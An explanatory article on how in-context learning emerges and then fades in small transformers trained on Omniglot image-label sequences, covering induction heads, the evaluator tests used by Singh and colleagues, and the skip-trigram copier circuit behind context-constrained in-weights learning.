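# Strategy coopetition between in-context and in-weights learning in transformers

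## In-context learning, in-weights learning and the fading of the first

Strategy coopetition occurs when two strategies for the same task share parts of a neural network during training, so that one helps the other form but also competes with it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* to describe what they observed in small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Early in training, their networks answered from examples in the input. Much later, with no change in the training data, that ability faded and a strategy that relies on memory replaced it.

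A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a prediction. The tokens may be pieces of text, but in most of the experiments below they are images and labels. The transformer's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine the prediction. During training, gradient descent changes the weights slightly after each batch of sequences to lower the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the right answers. The weights don't change after training.

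*In-weights learning* (IWL) means answering from mappings stored in the weights during training, without help from the input. Suppose every drawing of the letter X has the label 23 throughout training. The network then receives a few pairs of other letters and other labels, followed by a new drawing of X, and outputs 23, even though that label doesn't appear in the input.

*In-context learning* (ICL) means answering from the example-label pairs in the input (the "context"), without changing the weights. Here the network might receive drawings of two letters that never occurred in training, one labeled 0 and the other labeled 1, and then a new drawing of the first letter. The right output is 0. If the two labels were swapped, the same weights would have to output 1.

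Papers use "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure it as the drop in a language model's loss from early to late positions in a text. The work on fading uses the narrower sense of learning a task from a few examples.

Researchers could produce this narrower ability on purpose well before large language models existed. They reshuffled the labels for every training sequence, so the network couldn't rely on memorized labels and had to use the context. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed the ability without this reshuffling, which raised the question of where the ability came from.

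### Attention heads and composition

Attention heads are the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of describing these heads that most later work on the subject has adopted. Each position in the sequence has a vector, its *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token there. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its results back to them.

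A head multiplies the vector *x* at each position by three weight matrices. The products are a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To find out how much position *i* should take from an earlier position *j*, the head computes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax function then turns the scores for position *i* into positive weights that add up to one. Leaving out a scaling constant,

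$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the *attention pattern*, and position *i* "attends to" position *j* when $A_{ij}$ is large. The head multiplies a weighted mixture of values by a matrix $W_O$ to get the vector $h_i$, which it adds to the residual stream at position *i*.

Queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what information is passed on. An experimenter can fix a head's attention pattern and see what the head copies when it attends to a given token, or leave the copying alone and study only where the head attends.

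A layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output. Ordinary transformers also contain blocks called MLPs. Elhage and colleagues left these out because they had made much less progress in understanding them. The two-layer transformers in the 2025 coopetition paper are also "attention-only", because such a small network was enough to reproduce the behaviour under study.

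In a two-layer transformer, a head in Layer 2 reads vectors to which Layer 1 has already added its output. *Q-composition* occurs when that output affects the later head's queries, *K-composition* when it affects the keys, and *V-composition* when it affects the values. Changes to queries or keys alter where the later head attends, while changes to values alter what it moves from there. Without composition, a two-layer attention-only network amounts to a one-layer network with more heads.

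### The induction circuit

The best-known product of composition is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B. It pairs a *previous-token head* in the first layer with an *induction head* in the second.

1. In Layer 1, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information forward. The vector at B now contains a trace of A as well as B itself.
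2. In Layer 2, the induction head computes a key for each position. Because of the trace, the key at B encodes "the token before this one was A". This is K-composition.
3. The query at the final A encodes a match for exactly that key, so the final A attends to B.
4. The head's value carries the identity of B to the final position, where it raises the score of B as the next output.

One layer is not enough for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A share no information at the start, so a head cannot match them until an earlier layer has written A into B's position. A single layer can still copy tokens, but only by using general statistics about which tokens tend to go together.

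The circuit does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of text don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by this kind of behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of the token it attends to. They also argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only models, where disabling the heads sharply reduced in-context learning, but they describe it as correlational for large models, which makes the broad claim less secure.

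Induction heads work in much the same way on image-label sequences. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the letters stand for images and the digits for labels. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes each image and its label as being together in a single token after Layer 1. The final A then matches the label token that contains information about A, and the induction head copies the 0.

Such a circuit can be slow to learn. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of this form, with the labels reshuffled every time. The loss first plateaued at log 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a network that puts equal weight on the two labels in the context. It then dropped suddenly to near zero as the induction heads formed, with accuracy at 99.99%. The plateau probably occurs because the circuit needs several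 parts at once. A previous-token head presumably does little to lower the loss until a later head uses its output, and an induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head exists.

### From burstiness to transience

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, looked for the origin of in-context learning in the training data. They noted that natural language is "bursty", meaning that a rare word tends to appear several times in one document and then not at all for a long while. They built an artificial task in which they could vary this property.

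Their experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A single drawing is an *exemplar*, and the drawings that share a label in training make up a *class*. Each training sequence consisted of eight exemplar-label pairs followed by a *query*, an exemplar whose label the network had to predict. In a *bursty sequence*, three of the eight pairs came from the query's class. Another three came from one other class, so that the network could not succeed just by repeating the most common label. In the remaining, non-bursty sequences, the pairs were sampled at random from all classes.

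Because each class kept the same label throughout training, a network could solve a bursty sequence either by finding the matching exemplar in the context or by remembering the label, and both routes gave the same answer. To see which one a network had taken, Chan and colleagues used test sequences that only one route could solve. For in-context learning, they took two classes absent from training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so that only the context could help. For in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the query's class out of the context. Guessing would be right half the time on the first test and about once in 1,600 tries on the second.

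Increasing the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes, which made each class rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning emerged only when the data had both bursty sequences and many classes. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never performed above chance on the in-context test, even at the same size as the transformers. When all classes were equally frequent, no transformer kept both abilities at a high level, but the two coexisted when a few classes were very common and most were rare.

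An early sign of fading also appeared in some networks, which at first relied more on in-context learning and then shifted towards in-weights learning during training. This happened with data that contained many non-bursty sequences, where it is not very surprising. The context of a non-bursty sequence generally does not contain the answer, so in-context learning alone cannot minimise the loss and the network eventually has to memorise.

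Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ruled out that explanation by making every training sequence bursty. The context always contained three exemplars of the query's class with the correct label, so in-context learning was sufficient for the whole task. The model and data otherwise followed the earlier work, with 12-layer transformers, 64-dimensional vectors, 1,600 classes of 20 exemplars each, and sequences of eight pairs and a query. The largest change was in the length of training, from about 500,000 steps in Chan and colleagues' work to as many as 50 million.

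In-context accuracy rose, peaked some time after the point where the earlier runs had ended, and then declined. Meanwhile, accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline. Singh and colleagues named the effect *transience*. It appeared with both random seeds, in networks of different depths, and in a version of the task that replaced the images with vectors from a language model's vocabulary.

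The networks could not have been memorising repeated sequences, because training used only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. At 32 sequences per step, 50 million steps come to 1.6 billion sequences (the paper prints 640 million, apparently a slip), out of roughly 10<sup>27</sup>. But there were only 32,000 pairs of exemplar and label, so each pair appeared many times during training.

Singh and colleagues also raise a practical worry in the 2023 paper. Developers who want small, cheap language models often train them for far longer than makes the best use of computing power at that size, assuming that an ability stays once it has appeared. In these experiments, in-context learning appeared and then faded. However, the experiments did not include full language models, and the researchers suggest that the statistics of language may postpone the effect there.

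### Why it appears at all

In 2023, Singh and colleagues proposed that in-context learning fades because the circuits for in-context and in-weights learning compete for limited room in the residual stream. If so, the fading should be weaker in wider networks, and in-context learning did peak higher and decline more gently in networks with longer vectors. Greater width might simply make a network better at in-context learning, so they also trained networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which makes reduced competition the more plausible explanation. Penalties on large weights also slowed or stopped the fading in some settings, which fits the same explanation.

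The 2023 paper conjectures that in-weights learning wins the competition because it can be more exact. A softmax never puts quite all of its weight on one token, so an induction head's match with the context is always slightly blurred. A mapping stored in the weights need not have this defect, and small gains in confidence keep lowering the loss long after every answer is correct.

If this account is right, it explains why in-context learning fades but not why it emerges. It is odd that in-context learning forms at all, let alone dominates for millions of steps, when a rival strategy for the same space eventually gives a lower loss. The 2023 paper raised this question but left it open, briefly suggesting that quirks of optimisation or lucky initial weights might be responsible. In-context learning may form because it is quicker to learn, but the plateau in the 2024 experiments suggests that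 this explanation is incomplete, since an induction circuit can take a long time to form when the network has no other strategy available.

Singh and colleagues (2025) report that in-context learning eventually gives way to a hybrid strategy, *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL), rather than to pure in-weights learning. In CIWL, the model uses knowledge stored in its weights to pick the right label from among those in the context. CIWL develops slowly and shares some components with the induction circuit. They propose that in-context learning appears early because CIWL, as it develops, supplies a component that would otherwise be hard to learn.

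The term "coopetition", a blend of "cooperation" and "competition", comes from game theory, where it describes competitors who also cooperate. The paper's example is the Hollywood studios of the early twentieth century, which competed for talent and audiences but set common industry standards and negotiated jointly with the labour unions. In the paper's two-layer transformers, the competition takes place in Layer 1 and the cooperation in Layer 2.

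## The experiment that tells the strategies apart

ICL, pure IWL and CIWL all give the same answer on the training data used by Singh and colleagues (2025). To tell the strategies apart, the researchers built four sets of test sequences, called *evaluators*, that the network never trains on. Each set removes or scrambles some of the information in a normal sequence, so that only certain strategies still lead to the right label.

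### The task and the network

The task is a simplified version of the 2023 task. Each sequence has five tokens: an exemplar, its label, a second exemplar, its label, and the query. One of the two context exemplars always comes from the query's class and the other from a different class. Every training sequence is therefore bursty, though in such a short context this means only that the query's class appears once before the query, rather than three times as in 2023.

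The matching exemplar in the context is generally a different drawing from the query, so even a network that only copies labels from the context has to recognise two people's versions of a letter as the same letter.

Omniglot has too few characters for this experiment, so Singh and colleagues flipped and rotated the images and treated each version of a character as a separate class with its own label. This gives 12,984 classes, of which they used a random 12,800. With 20 exemplars per class, there are 256,000 exemplar-label pairs. Each class keeps the same label throughout training, so a network that solves the task from memory has to store 12,800 associations.

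ResNet18, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet photographs, turns each drawing into a vector, which the transformer receives as input. In their main 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues instead trained an image encoder from scratch along with the transformer.

The transformer has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and 64-dimensional vectors. The attention formula compares vectors without regard to their order, so the network learns an extra vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the vector of the token there. The choice to use these *learned absolute positional embeddings* turned out to matter in a network this small.

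Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the query's label, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> and 32 sequences per step. The network has only 16 attention heads, which makes it much easier to analyse than one with 12 layers.

### One example through four tests

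Suppose that throughout training the character X has the label 24, Y has 25, A has 37, and B has 41. A training sequence might be X 24 Y 25 X, and the correct output is 24.

ICL produces 24 by matching the final X with the first one and copying the label beside it. Pure IWL produces 24 from the stored association between X and 24, whatever the context contains. CIWL uses the same stored association, but only to choose between 24 and 25, the two labels in the context.

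The table shows how the strategies' answers differ across the tests. Where a cell contains two labels, the strategy has no basis for choosing between them, so each is equally likely.

| Sequence | Input | Counted as correct | ICL | Pure IWL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24 Y 25 X | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL test | X 0 Y 1 X | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 or 1 |
| IWL test | A 37 B 41 X | 24 | 37 or 41 | 24 | 37 or 41 |
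| CIWL test | A 24 B 41 X | 24 | 24 or 41 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | X 25 Y 24 X | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The ICL test replaces the training labels with 0 and 1, so the stored association between X and 24 is useless. Chan and colleagues had instead used characters absent from training. In 2023, Singh and colleagues switched to familiar characters with new labels, so that a low score could not be due to the network failing to recognise an unfamiliar drawing. They also tried other pairs of labels, such as 15 and 20, and found little difference.

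On the IWL test, neither the query's class nor its label appears in the context, so the network can output the correct label, 24, only if it has stored the pairing in its weights.

The CIWL test puts the correct label back but attaches it to the wrong character. In the example, 24 is paired with A, though it could have been paired with B instead. The context contains no other X to match, so ICL can only guess. CIWL succeeds because 24 is available and the weights associate it with X. Pure IWL would also succeed, so a high score on this test is not enough to establish CIWL. Singh and colleagues define the strategy as scoring above chance on the CIWL test and at chance on the IWL test.

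The Flip test swaps the labels of X and Y. The context now points to 25 and the stored association points to 24, so the strategies contradict each other. The test counts 25 as correct, which makes an accuracy of 1 a sign that ICL dominates and an accuracy of 0 a sign that CIWL does. (The 2025 paper prints the swapped labels as Y:25 X:24, which merely repeats the training labels. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, has the correct version, X:25 Y:24.)

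A network can do well on both the ICL test and the CIWL test at the same stage of training, because each test disables the strategy that the other measures. The Flip test is needed to show which strategy determines the output when both are available. A Flip accuracy of 0.5 can mean that two developed strategies are evenly matched, or that the network has learned neither and is guessing, so it can only be interpreted alongside the other two scores.

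### In-context accuracy

Singh and colleagues score the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests by *in-context accuracy*. They compare the network's scores for only the two labels in the context, ignoring the other 12,798, and count the higher one as the answer. Chance is therefore 0.5 on all three tests, so their curves can share one plot. On the ICL test, a high score for label 24 also doesn't help pure IWL, since 24 is not one of the two options.

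This measure is meaningless on the IWL test. Both labels in the example, 37 and 41, are wrong, so even a network with a perfect memory would have an in-context accuracy of zero. The researchers instead use ordinary accuracy over all 12,800 labels, where chance is about 0.008%.

In-context accuracy can also make a weak memory look better than it is. A network that ignores the context might, when it receives X, rank 24 only 3,000th among the 12,800 labels, and so almost never output it. But 24 would still outrank a randomly chosen label about three times in four. The network would therefore score about 75% on the CIWL test, because the scoring, not the network, restricts the choice to two labels.

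This could be checked when Singh and colleagues continued the main run to 16 times its original length and plotted ordinary accuracy for every test. The CIWL curve still levelled off at a high value even though the network could choose any of the 12,800 labels, so the network itself was narrowing the choice to the labels in the context.

### From one strategy to the other

After an initial flat stretch, the induction heads form in Layer 2. Accuracy on the ICL test rises, and the Flip score climbs to its peak, where the output follows the context. Accuracy on the CIWL test then rises, and the two strategies coexist from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences while the Flip score falls. The score passes 0.5, where the strategies are about equally strong, and eventually reaches 0. By then ICL has faded, and accuracy on the CIWL test ends at 98.7%.

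So the takeover is gradual. For a long time, the network can both label X correctly from a context with arbitrary labels and pick out X's training label when that label appears beside the wrong character. The Flip score shows that the balance between these abilities shifts well before ICL disappears.

The period of coexistence runs from roughly step 94,000 to step 625,000. At 32 sequences per step, if the queries are spread evenly over the classes, each class has been the query about 230 times at the start of this period and about 1,560 times by the end. This gives a rough idea of how much training it takes for the memory-based strategy to prevail. The longest runs in the 2023 experiments used 80 times as many sequences as the small network had seen by the end of the overlap. Producing the effect faster is useful because the later experiments require many training runs with some part of the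 network held fixed.

Singh and colleagues repeated the standard run with a few random seeds. Changing the data seed, which determines how the sequences are generated and ordered, made little or no difference. Changing the model seed, which determines the initial weights, shifted the timing of the fade but left the general shape of every curve the same, so the order of events doesn't depend on one particular initialisation. The figures of 3 million and 20 million come from the main run and would change somewhat with a different initialisation. The curves are more sensitive to other choices, such as the positional encoding and the numbers of classes and exemplars.

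### Almost no pure in-weights learning

At the end of the extended run, accuracy on the IWL test was 0.08%, ten times chance but only about one correct answer in 1,250. Singh and colleagues note that this could be noise or a trace of real in-weights learning.

They looked for such a trace by switching off every attention head. This leaves only the direct path from the query's own vector to the output, so no information from the context can reach the query. In-context accuracy on the CIWL test was still 62.46%, against a chance level of 50%. The direct path therefore holds some information about the labels, but it is very imprecise. The score corresponds to the correct label ranking, on average, about 4,800th out of 12,800.

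The reverse experiment removed the direct path but preserved the heads' contribution, and accuracy fell only from 98.74% to 96.72%. The network has a small pure in-weights mechanism, but nearly all of its performance comes from heads that attend to the context.

The most telling comparison is between the IWL test (A 37 B 41 X) and the CIWL test (A 24 B 41 X), which differ in a single label. Neither input contains another X or any evidence that X goes with 24. Yet the network almost always fails the IWL test and almost always passes the CIWL test. Its weights contain the association between X and 24 in some form, but the network can hardly use it unless 24 is in the context to be selected.

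This way of remembering fits the training data. Every training sequence contains the correct label, so the network only has to pick which of two labels goes with the query. A memory good enough for that may be much too weak to retrieve the correct label out of 12,800.

### A different reading of the 2023 result

In 2023, Singh and colleagues concluded that in-context learning "gives way to" in-weights learning. This was reasonable, since their main tests measured only those two strategies.

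The slow rise in accuracy on the IWL test was harder to explain, because accuracy on the training sequences was 100%. If the networks had been switching to pure IWL, the test should have been easy, since it used familiar characters with their usual labels and changed only the context, which pure IWL ignores. Something other than pure IWL must have been solving many of the training sequences as ICL declined.

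The 2023 paper correctly attributes the low scores to differences between the test and training sequences, but does not specify which difference matters. In the thesis, Singh identifies it as the absence of the correct label from the context, and gives this as the reason for building the CIWL test. The researchers' ICML slides for the 2025 work also introduced CIWL as the answer to why IWL accuracy stays near zero.

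Transformers are capable of pure IWL despite these low scores. Chan and colleagues' networks reached high accuracy on the IWL test when the training data included non-bursty sequences, which forced them to memorise.

An appendix to the 2023 paper contained early versions of both new tests. One was an IWL test in which the correct label replaced a random label in the context. Accuracy was higher and began to rise sooner than on the ordinary IWL test. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks were copying labels from the context, and their discussion mentions the possibility that context narrows down the outputs and stored knowledge selects among them.

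The other early version was a flipped test, borrowed from research on large language models. With 1,600 classes, accuracy on it never exceeded 0.5, so the context never fully overrode the training labels. With 12,800 classes, accuracy rose above 0.5 and then declined, and the decline appeared earlier than on the ordinary ICL test. At the time, the researchers interpreted an accuracy of 0 on the flipped test as in-weights learning, but pure IWL and CIWL give the same answer on it, as the table above shows, so the test could not distinguish them. For their main results, they kept the tests from Chan and colleagues' work to make comparison easier.

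The new reading is a little less certain for the original 12-layer networks. The appendix experiments were shorter than the main runs, used fixed image vectors, and did not separate the strategies as cleanly as the 2025 tests do. Singh and colleagues nevertheless think the larger networks also ended up with CIWL, and it is hard to explain perfect training accuracy alongside poor IWL scores otherwise.

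The correction matters for explaining why ICL fades. If pure IWL replaced ICL, the attention heads that read labels from the context would no longer contribute to the answer. But CIWL still requires heads that find a label in the context and copy it to the output, as induction heads do.

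## How context-constrained in-weights learning works

In the fully trained network, the heads that find and copy the label are all in Layer 2. Given the CIWL test sequence A 24 B 41 X, they attend from the final X to 24, the label X had in training, and copy it to the output, even though 24 follows A in this sequence.

Singh and colleagues call these heads *skip-trigram copiers*. Elhage and colleagues use "skip-trigram" for a pattern of three tokens, A … B C, in which an earlier token A makes C more likely to follow B. In one of their examples, an earlier mention of Israel makes "nes" more likely after "K", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. In a copier, A and C are the same token, as in 24 … X 24. Such copying was very common in the one-layer language models that Elhage and colleagues studied. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree.

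A single head can't represent every set of skip-trigrams A … B → C. Its attention depends only on A and B, and what it adds to the output depends only on A and C. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Copiers avoid this problem because attending to a label only needs to make that same label more likely.

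This also indicates that the stored knowledge takes effect in the match between the query for X and the key for 24. Only that match is specific to the class, because a copier treats all labels alike once it attends to them. If 24 is missing from the context, as in the IWL test, its key is missing too, so the model can't copy 24.

### Attention to the right label

Singh and colleagues averaged the attention from the query over many CIWL test sequences at the end of training, separately for sequences with the correct label in the second position and those with it in the fourth. In both cases, all eight heads attended mainly to the correct label.

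The same held for training sequences and for the Flip test. On the Flip test sequence X 25 Y 24 X, the trained network's heads attend to 24. A head that matched drawings would attend to 25, which comes right after the first X. The heads' attention therefore follows the training labels even when the sequence contains a matching drawing.

The average weight on the correct label levels off at about 0.8. The heads attend almost entirely to labels, so most of the remaining 0.2 goes to the incorrect one. If $s_{24}$ and $s_{41}$ are the scores that the two labels receive from the query, and the other tokens receive no attention, the softmax reduces to

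$$A_{24} = \frac{e^{s_{24}}}{e^{s_{24}} + e^{s_{41}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{24}-s_{41})}} .$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, and a weight of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of about 1.4.

### Copying the label

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information but not how the head uses it. A head could attend to 24 and have no effect on the output, or even lower the score of 24.

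Singh and colleagues therefore clamped the attention of each Layer 2 head in turn, with the other seven switched off. They replaced the head's own attention pattern with one that gave the correct label a weight they chose and the incorrect label the remaining weight. They then ran the head's output through the rest of the network and recorded the accuracy over 5,000 CIWL test sequences.

If *a* is the weight on 24, the head's output is

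$$h = W_O\big(a\, v_{24} + (1-a)\, v_{41}\big).$$

If the head copies both labels equally well, the first term raises the score of 24 in proportion to *a*, and the second raises the score of 41 in proportion to 1 − *a*. If we ignore the rescaling of vectors that transformers normally perform, the lead of 24 over 41 is proportional to the difference between the two attention weights, 2*a* − 1. Such a copier should therefore favour 24 when *a* is above 0.5 and 41 when it is below.

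In the measurements, the network's predictions followed the clamped weight almost perfectly for every head. Because the experimenters set the attention themselves, this is causal evidence that each head copies the label it attends to.

Testing each head on its own matters because a network can have spare copies of the same mechanism, so a capable head can seem unimportant when it is the only one switched off. In 2024, Singh and colleagues switched off single induction heads in a network trained on reshuffled labels. Only removing the strongest head had a noticeable effect, and that effect was just one percentage point. Yet several of the other heads could do much of the task when each was the only one active in its layer.

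### What Layer 2 takes from Layer 1

Switching off Layer 1 altogether greatly reduces accuracy. Layer 1 could be writing part of the answer itself, or the heads in Layer 2 could depend on its output.

To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues used an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a network to see what it contributes. They ran the network normally and recorded the activity of Layer 2. They then ran it again without the outputs of the Layer 1 heads, restoring some of the recorded Layer 2 quantities and letting the network recompute the rest. The table shows the resulting in-context accuracy on the CIWL test, where chance is 50%.

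| Where Layer 1's contribution is missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the intact network) | 98.7% |
| The direct path from Layer 1 to the output | 98.5% |
| Layer 2 values | 59.3% |
| Layer 2 keys | 57.5% |
| Layer 2 queries | 95.4% |

The 98.5% result isolates what Layer 1 adds to the output without going through Layer 2. That contribution is negligible, so the skip-trigram copiers are only in Layer 2. The 2024 networks gave a similar result for induction, with a loss of 0.01 percentage points.

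Removing Layer 1's contribution from the values doesn't change where the Layer 2 heads attend, but the information they copy is then of little use. Accuracy falls to 59.3%, so the copying depends heavily on Layer 1 (V-composition). When the keys lack that contribution, the heads could still copy a label correctly but no longer reliably attend to the right one, and accuracy falls to 57.5% (K-composition). The queries depend on Layer 1 much less, as accuracy is still 95.4% when they lack its contribution.

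The keys and values that matter here belong to the label tokens, and the query belongs to the final drawing. Layer 1 therefore contributes mainly to the labels' vectors. The final drawing's vector already contains nearly everything Layer 2 needs from it.

The heads may not be responsible for the accuracy that remains when the keys or values are damaged. Both ablations leave the direct path from the query to the output intact, and that path alone scores 62.46%, which is higher than the network's accuracy under either ablation. Heads with damaged keys or values therefore appear to lower accuracy slightly.

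Elhage and colleagues explain that the direct path in a language model can only learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Here, the direct path links each drawing loosely to its label, and it adds only about two percentage points when the heads are intact.

### One layer is enough

The strong dependence on Layer 1 is odd, because a skip-trigram doesn't need two layers. A head can compute a key and a value from the vector of the label 24 without an earlier head changing that vector first.

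Singh and colleagues confirmed this by training a one-layer transformer on the same bursty data. It learned CIWL as well as the two-layer network did. All its heads attended to the correct label in either position, and the clamping test showed they were all copiers. ICL never appeared, as one would expect without a second layer to form an induction circuit.

The ablations show that the trained two-layer network relies on Layer 1, but it could in principle have learned the same strategy without Layer 1. It probably didn't because the same Layer 2 heads had earlier been part of the induction circuit, which can't work without Layer 1.

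### Thousands of associations in eight small heads

The Layer 2 heads have very little capacity for their task. The network has to associate 12,800 classes with their labels, and each association has to work for all 20 drawings in the class. But each head compares queries with keys in only eight dimensions. If the associations were divided evenly among the eight heads, each head would handle 1,600, or 200 per dimension.

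The query and key matrices in Layer 2 contain only 8,192 numbers (eight heads, each with two 64-by-8 matrices). This is fewer than the number of associations, so much of the memory is probably in the vectors that the network learns for the labels. Even so, this information can affect a head's attention only through an eight-dimensional comparison.

A theoretical result from Adler (2025), *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives a rough idea of how tight this is. For a single attention layer to reliably encode relations between tokens, the total number of key dimensions across all heads has to grow roughly as the number of relations divided by the length of the token vectors. For 12,800 relations and 64-dimensional vectors, that ratio is 200, while the eight heads have 64 key dimensions in total. The comparison is loose, because the result holds only up to logarithmic factors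 and Adler's task is slightly different, but it suggests that we should expect some interference between the associations. Adler also finds that several small heads have less of this interference than one large head with the same total number of dimensions, even when each query has only one correct target, as it does here.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the associations in *superposition*, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes errors when interfering features are active together, so superposition works best when only a few features are active at a time. That is the case here, since each sequence involves a choice between just two labels.

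Suppose one head has nearly the same key for labels 24 and 41. It can't help much with the sequence A 24 B 41 X, but those two labels rarely appear in the same sequence, and another head may be able to distinguish them. The first head would still be useful for most other sequences.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* discusses a different reason why skip-trigrams might need superposition. If more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads, the network can't give each one its own head. The copiers don't have this problem, because each label is the source of only one skip-trigram. Instead, the large number of classes pushes them toward superposition.

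### Sharpening one head

The idea of superposition came from two peculiarities in the attention patterns. On average, all eight heads seem to do the same thing, and none puts nearly all its weight on the correct label. But when Singh and colleagues compared two heads on individual sequences, their attention often differed considerably. This suggests that the task is divided among the heads in some way that averaging conceals.

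Singh and colleagues then asked whether the imperfect attention serves a purpose. They lowered the *temperature* of the softmax in one head, which means dividing the scores by a number *T* smaller than 1:

$$A_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m/T)} .$$

Lowering *T* sharpens the attention. With two labels, a split of 0.8 to 0.2 at *T* = 1 becomes about 0.94 to 0.06 at *T* = 0.5. In these tests, the head could attend only to labels, so that attention to irrelevant tokens couldn't distort the results.

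Sharpening any one head in Layer 2 improved performance when that head was the only one active in the layer. Training could have produced the same sharpening by making the queries or keys longer, so it is surprising that it didn't. But when all eight heads were active, sharpening one often made the whole network worse.

A plausible explanation is that moderate attention weights limit the damage from a head's mistakes. Sharpening widens the gap between a head's attention to the two labels without changing which one gets more. If a head attends slightly more to the wrong label, the other heads can usually outweigh it, but they may not be able to after sharpening. Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that the heads use the whole range of attention weights instead of just selecting one label.

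In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, the strongest induction head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other induction heads together. Singh and colleagues described those heads as additive because each contributed separately to the same answer. They see the sharpening results as evidence of non-additive interactions, where the best behavior for one head depends on what the others do.

The results may not require superposition, however. If each head had learned only some of the associations well, the heads would also differ from sequence to sequence. Sharpening such a head would amplify its guesses about the classes it had learned badly, which could lower overall accuracy even if the heads' outputs simply added up. No experiment has yet located the individual skip-trigrams in the weights. Singh and colleagues call the hypothesis somewhat speculative and the evidence preliminary.

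### Evidence from other models

Superposition across attention heads seems possible. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, describes a toy model in which two heads had to do the work of five. Each of the five original heads had its own attention pattern and its own way of transforming what it moved. The compressed model arranged the five in a geometric pattern much like those known from superposition elsewhere in neural networks. This tended to happen only when the matrices that determine what a head moves had few nonzero entries. The copiers all move the same kind of information and differ in where they attend, so the toy model isn't a close match for them.

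*Sparse autoencoders* break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Singh and colleagues suggest adapting them to attention. The adapted version might replace the eight heads with 12,800 sparse ones, each representing a single skip-trigram, which would test the hypothesis much more directly.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried something similar on language models. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer, using a penalty that encourages each skip-trigram to have its own head. Some of the new heads did represent specific skip-trigrams, but the results were messy, and the researchers suspect they hadn't optimised the training well enough.

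Another of their methods, which worked better, approximated an attention layer of an 18-layer model with 100,000 features, each able to draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features were harder to interpret. They consider this moderate evidence for superposition across heads, but ask readers to treat the report like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

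These features take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Jermyn and colleagues regard explaining this as the main unsolved problem. Attention is also the part of the computation that matters most for CIWL, where the match between a drawing and its label determines the answer.

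## What changes in the network when one strategy replaces the other

Singh and colleagues trace the trained network's unnecessary dependence on Layer 1 to the earlier strategy. They find that the heads that copy labels for CIWL previously acted as induction heads for ICL, and that they work in nearly the same way after the switch. The switch changes the information that Layer 1 adds to the label tokens.

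*Induction strength* is the attention from the query to the label that ICL would copy, minus the attention to the other label. On the Flip test sequence X 25 Y 24 X, this is the weight on 25 minus the weight on 24. The average induction strength of the Layer 2 heads rises early in training and later turns negative, so their attention shifts from the label that ICL would copy to the other label. This shift could come from a change in Layer 2 itself or from Layer 1 altering the vectors that the Layer 2 heads take as input.

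### Both circuits on one sequence

The table compares the two circuits on the same Flip test sequence. In training, X had the label 24 and Y had 25.

| | ICL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 at the token 25 | attends to the X before it | attends to 25 itself |
| What the vector at 25 gains | the identity of X | something stored for 25, the training label of Y |
| Layer 1 at the token 24 | attends to the Y before it | attends to 24 itself |
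| What the vector at 24 gains | the identity of Y | something stored for 24, the training label of X |
| Where the final X finds a match in Layer 2 | at 25 | at 24 |
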